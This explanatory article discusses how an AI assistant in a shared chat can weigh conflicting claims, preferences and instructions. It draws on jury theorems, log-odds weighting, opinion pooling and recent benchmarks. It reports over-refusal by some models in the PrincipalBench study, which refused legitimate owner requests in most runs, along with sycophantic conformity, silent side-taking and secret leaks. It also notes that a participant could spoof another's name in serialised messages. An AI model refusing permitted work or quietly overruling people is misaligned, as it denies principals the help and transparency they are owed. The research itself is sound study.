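# How an AI assistant should weigh conflicting claims from several people

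## The problem: one assistant, several people, incompatible claims

An AI assistant is usually a large language model, a program trained first to continue text and then to answer requests. Most conversations with one involve a single person, but companies have also begun to place assistants in group conversations, where people can contradict each other and then ask the assistant for an answer. How it should weigh their claims is partly an old question. Mathematicians have asked since the eighteenth century how far to trust a majority, and psychologists have studied since the mid-twentieth century how people yield to a group. Most experiments that put language models in the same position date from 2025 and 2026.

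Four friends are planning a trip in a group chat. Ana writes that the city museum is closed on Monday. Ben and Carla say the same, but Dan says it is open. One of them asks the assistant to settle the matter because they want to buy train tickets tonight. Each friend is a speaker, meaning a participant who makes a claim. A source is where a speaker's information comes from. The four speakers may well have fewer than four sources, and none of them has said how they know.

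An assistant with a search tool should look up the opening hours first. But the museum's page may be out of date or omit that Monday's public holiday, and many group disputes are about things no website records, such as what the landlord promised in March. We will therefore assume that the assistant has only the chat to go on.

The assistant should weigh how likely each speaker is to be right and whether they found out independently. How many people agree, how insistent they are and who spoke last are only rough signs of this. Three friends who each checked separately are better evidence than one, Dan may be insisting because he walked through the museum last Monday, and a late message is sometimes a correction. But a model could follow one of these signs without weighing the claims. It could side with the majority and answer "closed", side with the most insistent person and answer "open"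 if Dan has posted his claim four times, or side with the last person to speak, so that the answer depends on timing.

It is also hard to tell when a model is taking a shortcut. The question has two possible answers and there are three shortcuts, so at least two of them always give the same answer. If Carla spoke last and the assistant answers "closed", we can't tell from one transcript whether it followed the majority, copied Carla, or weighed the claims properly.

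### How a group chat reaches the model

Several companies now offer assistants for shared conversations. Teams that use Slack, a workplace chat program, can add Claude Tag, which went into beta in June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) says that a single Claude deals with everyone in a channel and that anyone there can give it a task. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* describes a similar assistant, which colleagues call by name in a channel or thread and whose replies all participants can see. Messenger is closest to the case of the four friends. Meta's *Commands on Messenger* explains that people can mention Meta AI in an existing chat with others.

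Other products for private groups have not lasted. Users have been unable to start or join ChatGPT group chats since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gives August 18 as the date it starts withdrawing Group Chat from its consumer assistant. Many of the groups that share an assistant today are therefore work teams, often with a manager in the channel.

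The model behind such a product receives one long text, which software has divided into messages, each labelled with a role. The usual roles are "system" for the standing instructions of whoever runs the product, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies. When several people write, they have only the user role to share, so the software usually puts all their messages under it and adds names to tell them apart. Engineers call this step serialising.

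In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a native format, in which each person would have a separate role. None of the interfaces they tested offered one, so they serialised and tried three ways of marking who was speaking: the word "says" after the name, a colon after the name, and XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets around a piece of text. In the colon format, the museum chat would reach the model as a single user message, with "Ana:" before one claim and "Dan:" before another.

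The names are then only text, so unless the software prevents it, Dan could type a line that begins "Carla:" and make it look as if she agrees with him. A company can build its product differently from the interfaces that Yang and colleagues examined.

Training reinforces the assumption of a single user. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good example answers, and Yang and colleagues point out that the examples normally include only one user role. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training turns their preferences into a score for each answer, typically a single number. If Ana would rate "closed" highly and Dan would rate it poorly, a single number cannot record their disagreement.

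Nothing in this training supplies a rule for settling conflicts between people. Yang and colleagues suggest that, without one, models may favour assertive wording or the roles that appear most often. These tendencies resemble the shortcuts of siding with whoever is most insistent or with the majority. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests whether models follow explicit rules when several users have different authority, access rights or schedules, and does not test this suggestion.

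The third shortcut, trusting the last message, may come from the same training. When one person writes "closed on Monday" and a minute later "sorry, open", the second message is a correction, and a model that has learned from such chats is right to act on it. When four people share one user role, their messages can look much like those of one person who keeps changing their mind. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for the habit without assuming that the model defers to anyone.

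What the model receives can also differ from what the people in the chat see. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag, when someone mentions Claude partway through a thread, Claude receives only a window of the thread's messages, so an early claim in a long argument can drop out. When someone edits a message, Claude receives a note showing the old and new wording. When someone deletes a reply, Claude isn't notified and keeps the version it has already read.

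Suppose the friends are using Claude Tag, and Ben realizes he was wrong and deletes his message. The friends now see two claims against one, but the model still has three against one. Anthropic advises making the correction in a new reply. This matters more in a disagreement than in most other uses, because if someone only deletes a mistaken claim, the model still counts it.

An assistant can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping quiet. Claude Tag may join a conversation uninvited, and Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes how the company grades the model's choices about when to do so. The criteria include how confident Claude is in its response and whether a person is better suited to give it. Both would count against volunteering an opinion on the museum. But one of the friends has tagged the assistant, and Anthropic guarantees a response to a direct mention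 in a channel, though the assistant may still respond that it cannot tell.

### Conformity and sycophancy

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied how a majority affects a person's answers. He seated one real participant among several people who were secretly working for him. The group looked at a line, and each member in turn said aloud which of three other lines matched it in length. The right answer was obvious, but on some rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn, and many participants went along with them at least once.

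Conformity means abandoning the answer one would give alone for the answer others have given. Many museums close on Mondays, so a model might well answer "closed" without seeing the friends' messages. If it also answers "closed" in the group chat, it agrees with the majority but has not conformed to it. Researchers therefore need to know what the model would have answered without the others to identify conformity.

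The definition doesn't imply a mistake either. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two processes that lead people to conform. Under informational influence, a person moves toward others because their view is evidence, and under normative influence, to win acceptance or avoid rejection. One of Asch's participants might have thought "perhaps I am seeing this badly", and another "they are wrong, but I don't want to be the odd one out". Both would have given the same wrong answer aloud. The first might have gone home believing it, but the second would probably have answered correctly on a secret ballot, since normative influence is strongest where others can watch.

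An assistant should be open to informational influence, in the right amount. If three friends agree that the museum is closed, their agreement is some evidence that it is, and a model would be wrong to ignore it. A wish for their acceptance has no bearing on whether the museum is closed. Researchers can observe what a model does when only the social setting changes without settling whether it can wish for anything.

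Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, ran a test of this kind on six models. Their prompt placed the model in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. Neither fruit is the correct answer, so the colleagues' opinions provided little evidence. The researchers varied the circumstances of the vote and ran each version 120 times.

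Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' fruit more often when the ballot carried names than when it was anonymous. A fifth, GPT-5.1, barely reacted to the names but switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later performance evaluation. The sixth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, did not react to either change. In a separate comparison, the prompt stated that the colleagues had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting. Five models also moved toward the colleagues' choice in this case, which was reasonable because the colleagues knew something relevant.

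These results apply only in part to assistants. The prompts cast the model as a voting member of the meeting, and a model playing a person may simply reproduce what people do in meetings. An assistant answering a question about opening hours has no vote and no colleagues. The method is more transferable than the numbers. It holds the evidence fixed, changes who is watching or what is at stake socially, and checks whether the answer changes.

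Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user's stated belief. The word can also mean flattery about someone's poems or plans, but the museum case concerns a matter of fact. If Dan were alone with the assistant and said he was sure the museum was open, a sycophantic model would agree.

In the group chat, the tendency to please "the user" has no obvious target, because the model cannot agree with both Dan and Ana. The model could side with the majority, the loudest speaker, the latest speaker or whoever tagged the assistant. It could also try to please all four people by replying that both sides have a point, but only one side can be right about whether a museum is open on a given Monday.

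### Truth-tracking and fairness

An assistant tracks the truth to the extent that its answers depend on the facts. Across many questions of this sort, it would answer "closed" if the museum were closed and "open" if it were open. Being right often is not enough, because a model that answers "closed" whenever it is asked whether a museum is open on Monday will get a decent score even though its answers don't depend on the facts.

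An assistant is fair when it judges every speaker's claim by the same standard. It weighs a claim by the speaker's grounds and record, not by their rank, manner or the sort of person they are. It also represents each claim accurately in its reply, including the ones it rejects. Fairness doesn't require giving every claim equal weight. If Dan works at the museum's ticket desk, his word should count for more than Ana's, and that is fair to Ana because hers would count for more if she had the job.

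An assistant can be fair without being right, or right without being fair. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each looked at an old leaflet in good faith, and Dan is guessing. An assistant that properly considers what all four say may answer "closed" and be wrong. If the museum was closed, the same answer would be right, but the assistant would be unfair if it had skipped Dan's messages because his spelling is poor.

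A harder conflict arises when treating someone unfairly would make the assistant more accurate. Suppose Dan joined last week, and in chats like this one, recent joiners have been wrong more often than others. Giving his claims less weight because he is new might make the assistant more accurate over a thousand chats. Dan would still have a reasonable complaint, because he has never been wrong in this chat.

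On a question of fact, truth-tracking should mostly decide the answer, because all four friends will arrive at the same museum door on Monday and none of them gains from a wrong answer. Fairness governs how the assistant considers their claims and how its reply treats whoever turns out to be mistaken. This argument applies only when there is a fact to get right, so it doesn't help if the friends disagree about whether the museum is worth spending a Monday on.

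The assistant should therefore first work out what kind of disagreement it faces. If the disagreement is about facts, it should weight each speaker by reliability and discount claims that several speakers took from one source. It should then make sure that its conclusions on connected questions are consistent before wording an answer to the whole group.

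## Deciding whether people disagree about a fact, a preference or an instruction

People in a group chat can disagree about what is true, what they would like, or what the assistant should do. If they disagree about a fact, the assistant should give each speaker a weight based on reliability, the probability that the speaker is right on that kind of question. If they disagree about a preference, it should look for a fair compromise or suggest a vote. If their instructions conflict, it needs a rule about who has authority.

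The assistant has to identify the kind of disagreement first because a method that works for one kind can fail for another. If two colleagues say that a deadline is Wednesday and two say it is Friday, splitting the difference gives Thursday, which none of them believes. If one colleague likes green and another likes blue, comparing their track records doesn't help, since each knows their own taste best.

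Asking what would settle a disagreement helps the assistant tell which kind it is. When two people make incompatible claims of fact, at least one of them is wrong, and someone outside the chat could in principle find out who. Preferences such as "I'd like green" and "I'd like blue" can both be true, and they conflict only because the group has one thing to paint. Instructions such as "send it tonight" and "wait until Thursday" are neither true nor false. The assistant can't follow both, so someone with the right to decide has to choose.

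### A thread that contains all three

Ruth runs marketing at a small company, and Jonas, Mei and Paul work for her. They need a banner for a trade fair and are discussing it in a channel with an assistant that can send files to the print shop. Ruth writes that the shop needs the artwork by Friday, so the assistant should send nothing until she has checked it on Thursday. Jonas replies that he phoned the shop this morning and the deadline is Wednesday. Mei tells the assistant to send the file tonight and says a green background is better than blue. Paul agrees about the green, but Ruth prefers blue. Paul then asks the assistant to sort it out.

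The assistant should split the messages into separate claims, preferences and instructions, and then group these by the question they answer. Sorting whole messages won't work, because Ruth's first message contains both a claim and an instruction, and Mei's contains both an instruction and a preference.

| Question | Positions | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the shop need the file? | Ruth: Friday. Jonas: Wednesday. | Fact | Who is more likely to be right, given that Jonas reports a phone call |
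| What colour is the background? | Mei and Paul: green. Ruth: blue. | Preference | A compromise or a vote, unless the group has left the choice to one person |
| When should the assistant send the file? | Ruth: after her check on Thursday. Mei: tonight. | Instruction | Ruth's authority over the order |

Ruth's seniority lets her decide when the assistant sends the file, but it has no effect on when the shop needs it. She may still be the more reliable source on the deadline, for instance if she read it in the contract with the shop. Authority does matter when someone creates a fact by announcing it. If Ruth had written that her team must send her its comments by Friday, the deadline would be Friday because she sets it.

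Her instruction also depends on her claim. She wants to wait until Thursday because she thinks the shop will accept the file on Friday, but if Jonas is right, waiting will leave the team without a banner. The assistant should hold the file, tell her at once that Jonas phoned the shop and was told the deadline is Wednesday, and ask whether she can check the artwork sooner. If it treated her whole message as an instruction, it would wait without telling her and miss the deadline, and if it treated the whole dispute as factual, it might decide that Jonas is right and send the file tonight, against her orders.

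The wording of a message often doesn't show whether it is a claim of fact, a preference or an instruction. Mei's "green is better" is worded as a fact, but it is a preference if she means that she likes green. If she means that visitors can read white letters on green from further away, it is a factual claim, and the team could check it by printing two test sheets and walking down the corridor. "We're sending it on Thursday" may be a forecast when Paul writes it and an order when Ruth does. When the assistant can't tell which is meant and the answer matters, it should ask.

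Preferences can be hard to reconcile even after the assistant has recognised them. A two-to-one vote gives Mei and Paul the green they want, but Ruth may detest green while the other two barely care. A compromise such as a green banner with a blue border might suit everyone, or it might look bad. With three colours, a vote may not produce a winner, because one majority can prefer green to blue, another blue to red, and a third red to green. The assistant can lay out these options, but there is no right answer for it to find.

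### Weighting people in Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's task in a single formula. They treat each user as a principal, a person whose instructions the assistant should act on. The assistant should choose the action a that gives the largest value of

Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π).

Uᵢ is the action's utility to user i, or how well it serves them. It depends on the user's private context Cᵢ and level of authority pᵢ. The non-negative weight wᵢ is that user's priority. F is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the context that users share, C_share, and on an explicit policy, Π. For example, the policy can forbid the assistant to reveal one user's secrets to another, or to satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting request.

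Suppose each colleague except Jonas, who doesn't mind, gets a utility of 1 from their favourite background and 0 from the other. With equal weights, green scores 2 and blue scores 1. If Ruth has a weight of 3, blue wins by 3 to 2. The formula can't determine whether Ruth's taste should count three times as much as Mei's, so somebody has to choose the weights.

Ordinary weights work poorly for instructions, because enough junior colleagues could outvote Ruth on a matter she has the right to decide. Yang and colleagues therefore use lexicographic weights for conflicting instructions. The assistant first satisfies the person with the highest authority, and considers other people's requests only where they don't conflict with that person's.

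The formula has no weight for how likely a person is to be right. The shop's deadline affects the score by changing what each action achieves. If the deadline is Wednesday, sending the file on Thursday has no value for anyone. The assistant therefore needs a view of the facts before it can score any action. It can then use valid instructions to rule out some actions and choose among the rest by preference.

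To test the authority rule, Yang and colleagues gave simulated users authority levels from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for top executives. They prompted the model to follow the person with higher authority in any conflict and otherwise satisfy everyone. In one task, the model listed which instructions it accepted. They scored the list with F1, which penalises both accepting invalid instructions and leaving out valid ones. F1 is twice the number of correctly accepted instructions, divided by the number accepted plus the number that should have been accepted. If three of four requests are valid and the model accepts all four, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or about 0.86. If it accepts only two of the valid ones, it scores 0.8.

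In another task, each model carried out the users' instructions, and a program measured execution accuracy, the share of simple requirements the answer met, such as keeping a report under 100 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94.2% when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

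The conflict may not explain all of these drops, since the compatible and conflicting instructions came from different scenarios. Yang and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison on four other models, using the conflicting scenarios but keeping only the requests of a person with top authority. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but it hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Competing requests do lower some models' accuracy, but the other two had trouble with the same work even without the conflict.

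In another test, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and stated in the prompt that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models scored about the same as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, so it probably relied partly on job titles even though the prompt ruled them out. A model that relies on titles when weighing instructions might also believe a director over an intern about a print shop's opening hours, but these scores don't show whether it would.

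The meeting task in Muses-Bench comes closest to testing preferences. Every participant counts equally, and the model must find a time that suits all the required ones. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. The four models tested both ways had success rates 15 to 32 percentage points higher when a single organiser spoke for all the participants, with the same calendars and constraints. Keeping track of who wants what seems to be harder for them than finding a time slot. In one case, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 after a required participant had said he could only do 11:00 or 14:00.

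The benchmark tests preferences only with weights and utilities that Yang and colleagues fixed in advance. They leave cases where weights differ between people or depend on the task to future work. The benchmark also includes no factual disagreements like the one between Ruth and Jonas. Some simulated users falsely claim permission to see a secret, but the prompt lists who is authorised, so the model can check the claim without judging anyone's reliability.

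### Equal authority and no rule

Mei and Paul have the same rank. If Mei asks the assistant for a cautious announcement of the trade fair and Paul asks for a bold one, a rule about seniority won't help it choose between the requests.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, studied a similar conflict inside a single prompt. They told a model to be two opposed characters at once, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. The prompt gave both characters equal standing and included no rule for choosing between them. They tested five small and mid-sized models on eight such pairs, with 20 tasks for each pair, and used another language model to label the answers.

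The models took one side in 45% of answers, blended the two sides in 30%, answered separately from each side in 23%, and refused or asked which side to take in 2%. Of the blended answers, 35% leaned toward one character. The models favored the buyer especially often. For the buyer and seller pair, 48% of all answers took the buyer's side and 14% took the seller's, and 62% of the blended answers leaned toward the buyer.

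The models usually didn't mention that they had made a choice. When Lee and colleagues asked directly whether the two characters were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. When doing a task, they stated the conflict in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and mentioned nothing in 42%. A second judge model produced nearly the same split between taking sides, blending and separating, but the labels for acknowledging a conflict varied more between judges.

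Some of this silence is harmless, since an answer can be useful without explaining how the assistant reconciled two roles. It is more serious in a shared channel. If the assistant writes the bold announcement and doesn't mention Mei's request, she can't tell whether it missed her message or overruled her. The models could often recognise the conflict when asked, so a product could prompt them to look for one before they answer.

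The experiment used two characters described in one set of instructions, so the percentages may not carry over to a conversation with two people like Mei and Paul. Models more often answered each side separately when the prompt listed the characters one after the other, and more often took one side when it merged their traits without naming them. Switching between these formats changed the mix of answers nearly nine times as much as ordinary rewording did. Group chats usually attach a name to each message, which might make separate answers more common there.

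### People the assistant does not work for

A channel can also include people who aren't principals. Suppose the print shop's sales representative joins as a guest, confirms that the deadline is Wednesday, and asks the assistant to approve a more expensive glossy finish. The assistant should take the claim about the deadline seriously, because the representative is well placed to know it, but should not approve the finish, because the representative has no authority over the company's money.

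Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether models stay on the side of the person they act for while talking to someone whose interests may conflict with that person's. In one example from their benchmark, PrincipalBench, the model sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and has a secret minimum of $12,000. A buyer asks for the lowest price and then threatens to walk away. The model can fail by revealing the minimum, giving in, or hinting that the owner is in a hurry. It can also fail by being too defensive, for instance by refusing to summarise the owner's own notes for her.

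Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 such cases, each under three different system prompts. Nine models harmed the principal's interests in at most 19.5% of runs, three did so in at least 53.6%, and one was in between. Judges flagged the three worst models for leaking secrets in 3% of their runs and for refusing legitimate requests in 67%. For the nine better models, the figures were 12% and 14%.

The models that served their principals worst failed mainly by refusing to help them, and rarely by siding with the other party, even when the prompt contained no instructions about loyalty. Li and Shi also wrote a system prompt with seven rules for loyal behaviour, but it did not raise the three worst models to the level of the others. Across the prompts and training methods they tried, fewer leaks tended to come with more refusals.

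Loyalty should affect whose instructions the assistant follows and whose goals it pursues, but not what it believes. If the buyer says the car's mileage is higher than advertised, the buyer may well be right, and the owner needs to know. PrincipalBench measures whether the agent protects the principal's secrets and position, so a good score doesn't show that a model can accept a true statement from the other side.

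### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions mainly by where they come from. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' requests and, last, defaults that the context can override. All end users are on the same level, and when two instructions on the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one.

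In the banner thread, this gives an odd result if the software puts everyone's messages under the user role. Ruth told the assistant to wait and Mei later told it to send the file tonight, so on a literal reading Mei's instruction would override Ruth's. Other parts of the document count against that reading, since OpenAI also wants the model to consider the intentions behind instructions and to ask for confirmation before a costly action if a user may have made a mistake.

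The developer of the channel assistant could avoid the problem by stating in the developer instructions that Ruth decides on print orders. That instruction would outrank anything Ruth or Mei writes. Developers also need to be careful with quoted text, because OpenAI gives it no authority by default. If the software passes the thread to the model as a quotation, even Ruth's instruction counts only as information unless a higher-level instruction gives it authority.

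The rule about later messages covers only instructions, so it doesn't settle who is right about the deadline. OpenAI has since revised the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on topics including teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities, but none to the ranking of users.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests should count but whose instructions should not, such as a print shop's representative who is a third party in a conversation. Principals include users and operators (the companies and developers who build products on Anthropic's platform). An operator can tell Claude which users have authority over which matters, for example that one user directs a project's design and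 another its resources.

Dividing authority by subject suits the banner thread better than a single ranking. If the operator has put Mei in charge of design, she chooses the background and the team doesn't need to vote, while Ruth still controls the order. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that, outside a benchmark, authority should come from an explicit policy about ownership, delegation and consent, because seniority alone can reinforce imbalances of power. If the operator has provided no such information, the assistant has to work out who is in charge from the thread, which may not mention Ruth's job title.

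Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to consider the goal behind a request, and to voice concerns about a decision while respecting the person's right to make it. Ruth's goal is to have a banner at the fair, so Claude should warn her about Wednesday and let her decide about the order. To word that warning, Claude first has to judge how likely Jonas is to be right, and Ruth's authority over the order doesn't help with that.

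## Weighing claims about a single fact

Ruth and Jonas disagree about the print shop's deadline, and the four friends disagree about whether the museum is open. An assistant could settle either dispute by counting how many people support each answer. That works well if the speakers are equally reliable and more often right than wrong. If some are more reliable than others, their claims should get different weights, which can be determined using Bayes' theorem.

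### How often a majority is right

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about majorities, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists its assumptions. Exactly one of two possible answers is correct, and both are equally likely before anyone speaks. All the speakers have the same reliability, p, and err independently. The group adopts the majority's answer.

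If p is above 0.5, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. (The group sizes are odd, to avoid ties.) A majority of three is right if all three speakers are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p). With p = 0.6, that makes 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For any odd number N of speakers, the probability is

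P = Σ C(N, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N,

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick which h speakers are right.

| Reliability of each speaker | One speaker | Majority in a group of three | Majority in a group of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |

When each speaker's chance of being right is below 0.5, every extra pair of speakers makes the majority less likely to be right. Even sensible people can do worse than a coin on some kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. The friends could go wrong in the same way about a museum that normally closes on Mondays but opens on one particular holiday. Anyone who knew that a question was of this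 kind should believe the opposite of what most people say, but an assistant will rarely know.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, only the margin between the two sides matters. If each person is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. When p is 0.6, a split of three against one gives odds of 1.5² = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. Eleven against nine also gives 69%, although three against one sounds more decisive.

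### Weights for unequal speakers

Giving everyone an equal vote wastes information when some speakers are more reliable than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five people with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the two best members, who is right 90% of the time. But if the weaker members have less weight, and only break the tie when the two best disagree, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

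Finding the best general rule starts with a single claim. Dan, who is right about such things 90% of the time, says the museum is open. He would say this with probability 0.9 if the museum is open and 0.1 if it is closed, so his claim is nine times as likely if it is open. This number, p/(1 − p) with p = 0.9, is the likelihood ratio of his claim.

Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the odds we had before the message, the prior odds, by the likelihood ratio. If the speakers err independently, we can do this for each of them in turn. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

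log-odds of "open" = prior log-odds + Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) over those who say "open" − Σ ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) over those who say "closed".

Each speaker adds a log-odds weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), to the side they support, where p is the probability that the speaker is right. The museum is more likely open than closed if the weights for "open" add up to more than the weights for "closed". Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied this problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as three department heads who manage a firm. Shapley and Grofman reached the same weights, and credit a proof to both Nitzan and Paroush and Shapley's earlier work.

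| Reliability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Weight also grows faster than reliability, so it takes six independent speakers at 0.6 to outweigh one at 0.9. If an assistant weighted people in proportion to their reliability, two speakers at 0.6 would wrongly outweigh one at 0.9. No one should get a reliability of exactly 1, because their weight would be infinite and no contrary evidence could change the answer.

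A speaker's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the chat, though their influence does. Shapley and Grofman illustrate this with three people whose reliabilities are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best member's weight, 0.85, exceeds the other two weights combined, 0.20 + 0.41, so the best rule is to follow that person every time. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, the other two together reach 1.02 and can outweigh the best one. The best rule is then an ordinary majority vote, although the best member's weight hasn't changed. (The paper's own figures for these weights are smaller because they are base-10 logarithms, despite the label "ln". The base makes no difference to any decision.)

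The derivation assumes that a speaker is equally reliable whichever answer is true. If Carla says "closed" about every museum, she may often be right, but her message is not evidence that a museum is closed. In such cases the assistant should use the likelihood ratio, which is how often she says "closed" when a museum is closed, divided by how often she says it when a museum is open. For Carla that ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0.

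### The museum and the print shop

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each have a reliability of 0.6 and Dan has 0.9, perhaps because he lives near the museum and the others are going by memory. If the assistant has no view of its own, the prior odds are even. Dan's claim multiplies the odds for "open" by 9, and each of the other three claims divides them by 1.5. The odds are then 9/3.375, or about 2.67 to 1, so Dan's claim outweighs the other three combined and the probability that the museum is open is about 0.73.

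This result depends a good deal on Dan's reliability of 0.9. If it were 0.8, his claim would multiply the odds by only 4, and the probability of "open" would drop to 0.54. The reliabilities here are assumed, and "Estimating who is reliable" covers the separate problem of finding realistic ones. The assistant can at least check whether a slightly different estimate would change its answer.

The same arithmetic applies to the banner. If the deadline must be either Wednesday, as Jonas says, or Friday, as Ruth says, and Jonas is 90% reliable after his phone call while Ruth is 60% reliable from memory, then the odds for Wednesday are 9/1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 86%, which is ample reason to warn Ruth.

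### The assistant's own knowledge

Many museums close on Mondays, and an assistant can use that knowledge to set its prior. If it would give "closed" a probability of 0.7 without the friends' messages, the prior odds for "open" are 3/7. Multiplying these by 2.67, the likelihood ratio for the messages, gives odds of 1.14, or a probability of about 0.53 that the museum is open.

In log-odds, the sum is:

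| Contribution | Toward "open" |
|---|---|
| Prior, "closed" at 0.7 | −0.85 |
| Ana, Ben and Carla, 0.41 each | −1.22 |
| Dan | +2.20 |
| Total | +0.13 |

"Open" is still slightly ahead, but the assistant should say that the odds are nearly even and that someone should phone the museum. With a prior of 0.8 for "closed", the probability of "open" would be 0.4, making "closed" the more likely answer. The prior therefore works like one more speaker, whose weight is the log-odds of the assistant's own view. The assistant shouldn't let that view override the others just because it is the one answering, or drop it just because several people disagree.

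The assistant may count the same evidence twice. If Ana, Ben and Carla say "closed" only because most museums close on Mondays, the assistant's prior already includes their reason. Their claims are then not independent of the prior or of each other, a problem discussed in the next section.

The friends also have to decide whether to go, and the more likely answer may not be the one to act on. If a wasted trip would be three times as bad as missing a Monday when the museum was open, they should go only if the probability of "open" is above 0.75. Even with the 50/50 prior, that probability is only 0.73, so the assistant should say that the museum is probably open but advise them not to buy non-refundable tickets tonight. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, bring such considerations into the voting rule. Depending on the decision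 maker's preferences and the advisers' competence, the best rule may be a simple majority, following the expert, a weighted majority, or a vote that requires more support for one option than for the other.

### When speakers state probabilities

People sometimes give probabilities instead of flat claims. Dan might write that he is 80% sure the museum is open, while Ana puts the chance at 30%. The assistant then has to combine the two probabilities, a task statisticians call opinion pooling.

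*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies several rules to these two numbers. The linear pool is the ordinary average, 0.55. The geometric pool averages the log-odds and gives 0.57. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63. The results differ because the rules rest on different assumptions about how the speakers got their numbers.

Averaging is right when the two numbers describe alternative cases and only one applies. If a museum opens with probability 0.8 when Monday is a public holiday and 0.3 when it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.55. Geometric pooling is right when both reports restate the same evidence. If two people both say 0.8 after reading the same notice, the assistant should also assign 0.8. Multiplying the odds is right when each person has independent evidence and both started from an even prior. Two people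 who say 0.8 for separate reasons then justify odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

That last rule is the same log-odds sum. Suppose Dan started from even odds and is well calibrated, meaning that things he calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Then his "80% sure" carries the same weight as an unhedged claim from someone with a reliability of 0.8.

If everyone started from the same prior and it wasn't 50%, multiplying their odds counts that prior more than once. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that 70% of museums close on Mondays, and each then found a separate clue that raised their estimate to 80%. Multiplying their odds gives 94% for "closed". But both estimates include the same 70%, so the assistant has to divide by the prior odds of 7/3 once, which leaves 87%. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes the same principle in logarithms, adding the prior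 log-odds once and then adding what each expert's evidence contributes.

Linear and geometric pooling also differ in whether merging options can change the result. Suppose the museum could be open all day, open only in the afternoon, or closed. Ana gives these options 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and Ben gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both think there is a 50% chance that it is closed, and the linear pool also gives 50%. The geometric pool gives 56%, because it lowers the probability of the two options on which Ana and Ben disagree. If the assistant first merged those two options into "open", the geometric pool would also give 50%. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists coherent marginalisation, which means getting the same result whether or not options are merged first, as a property that the linear pool has and the geometric pool lacks.

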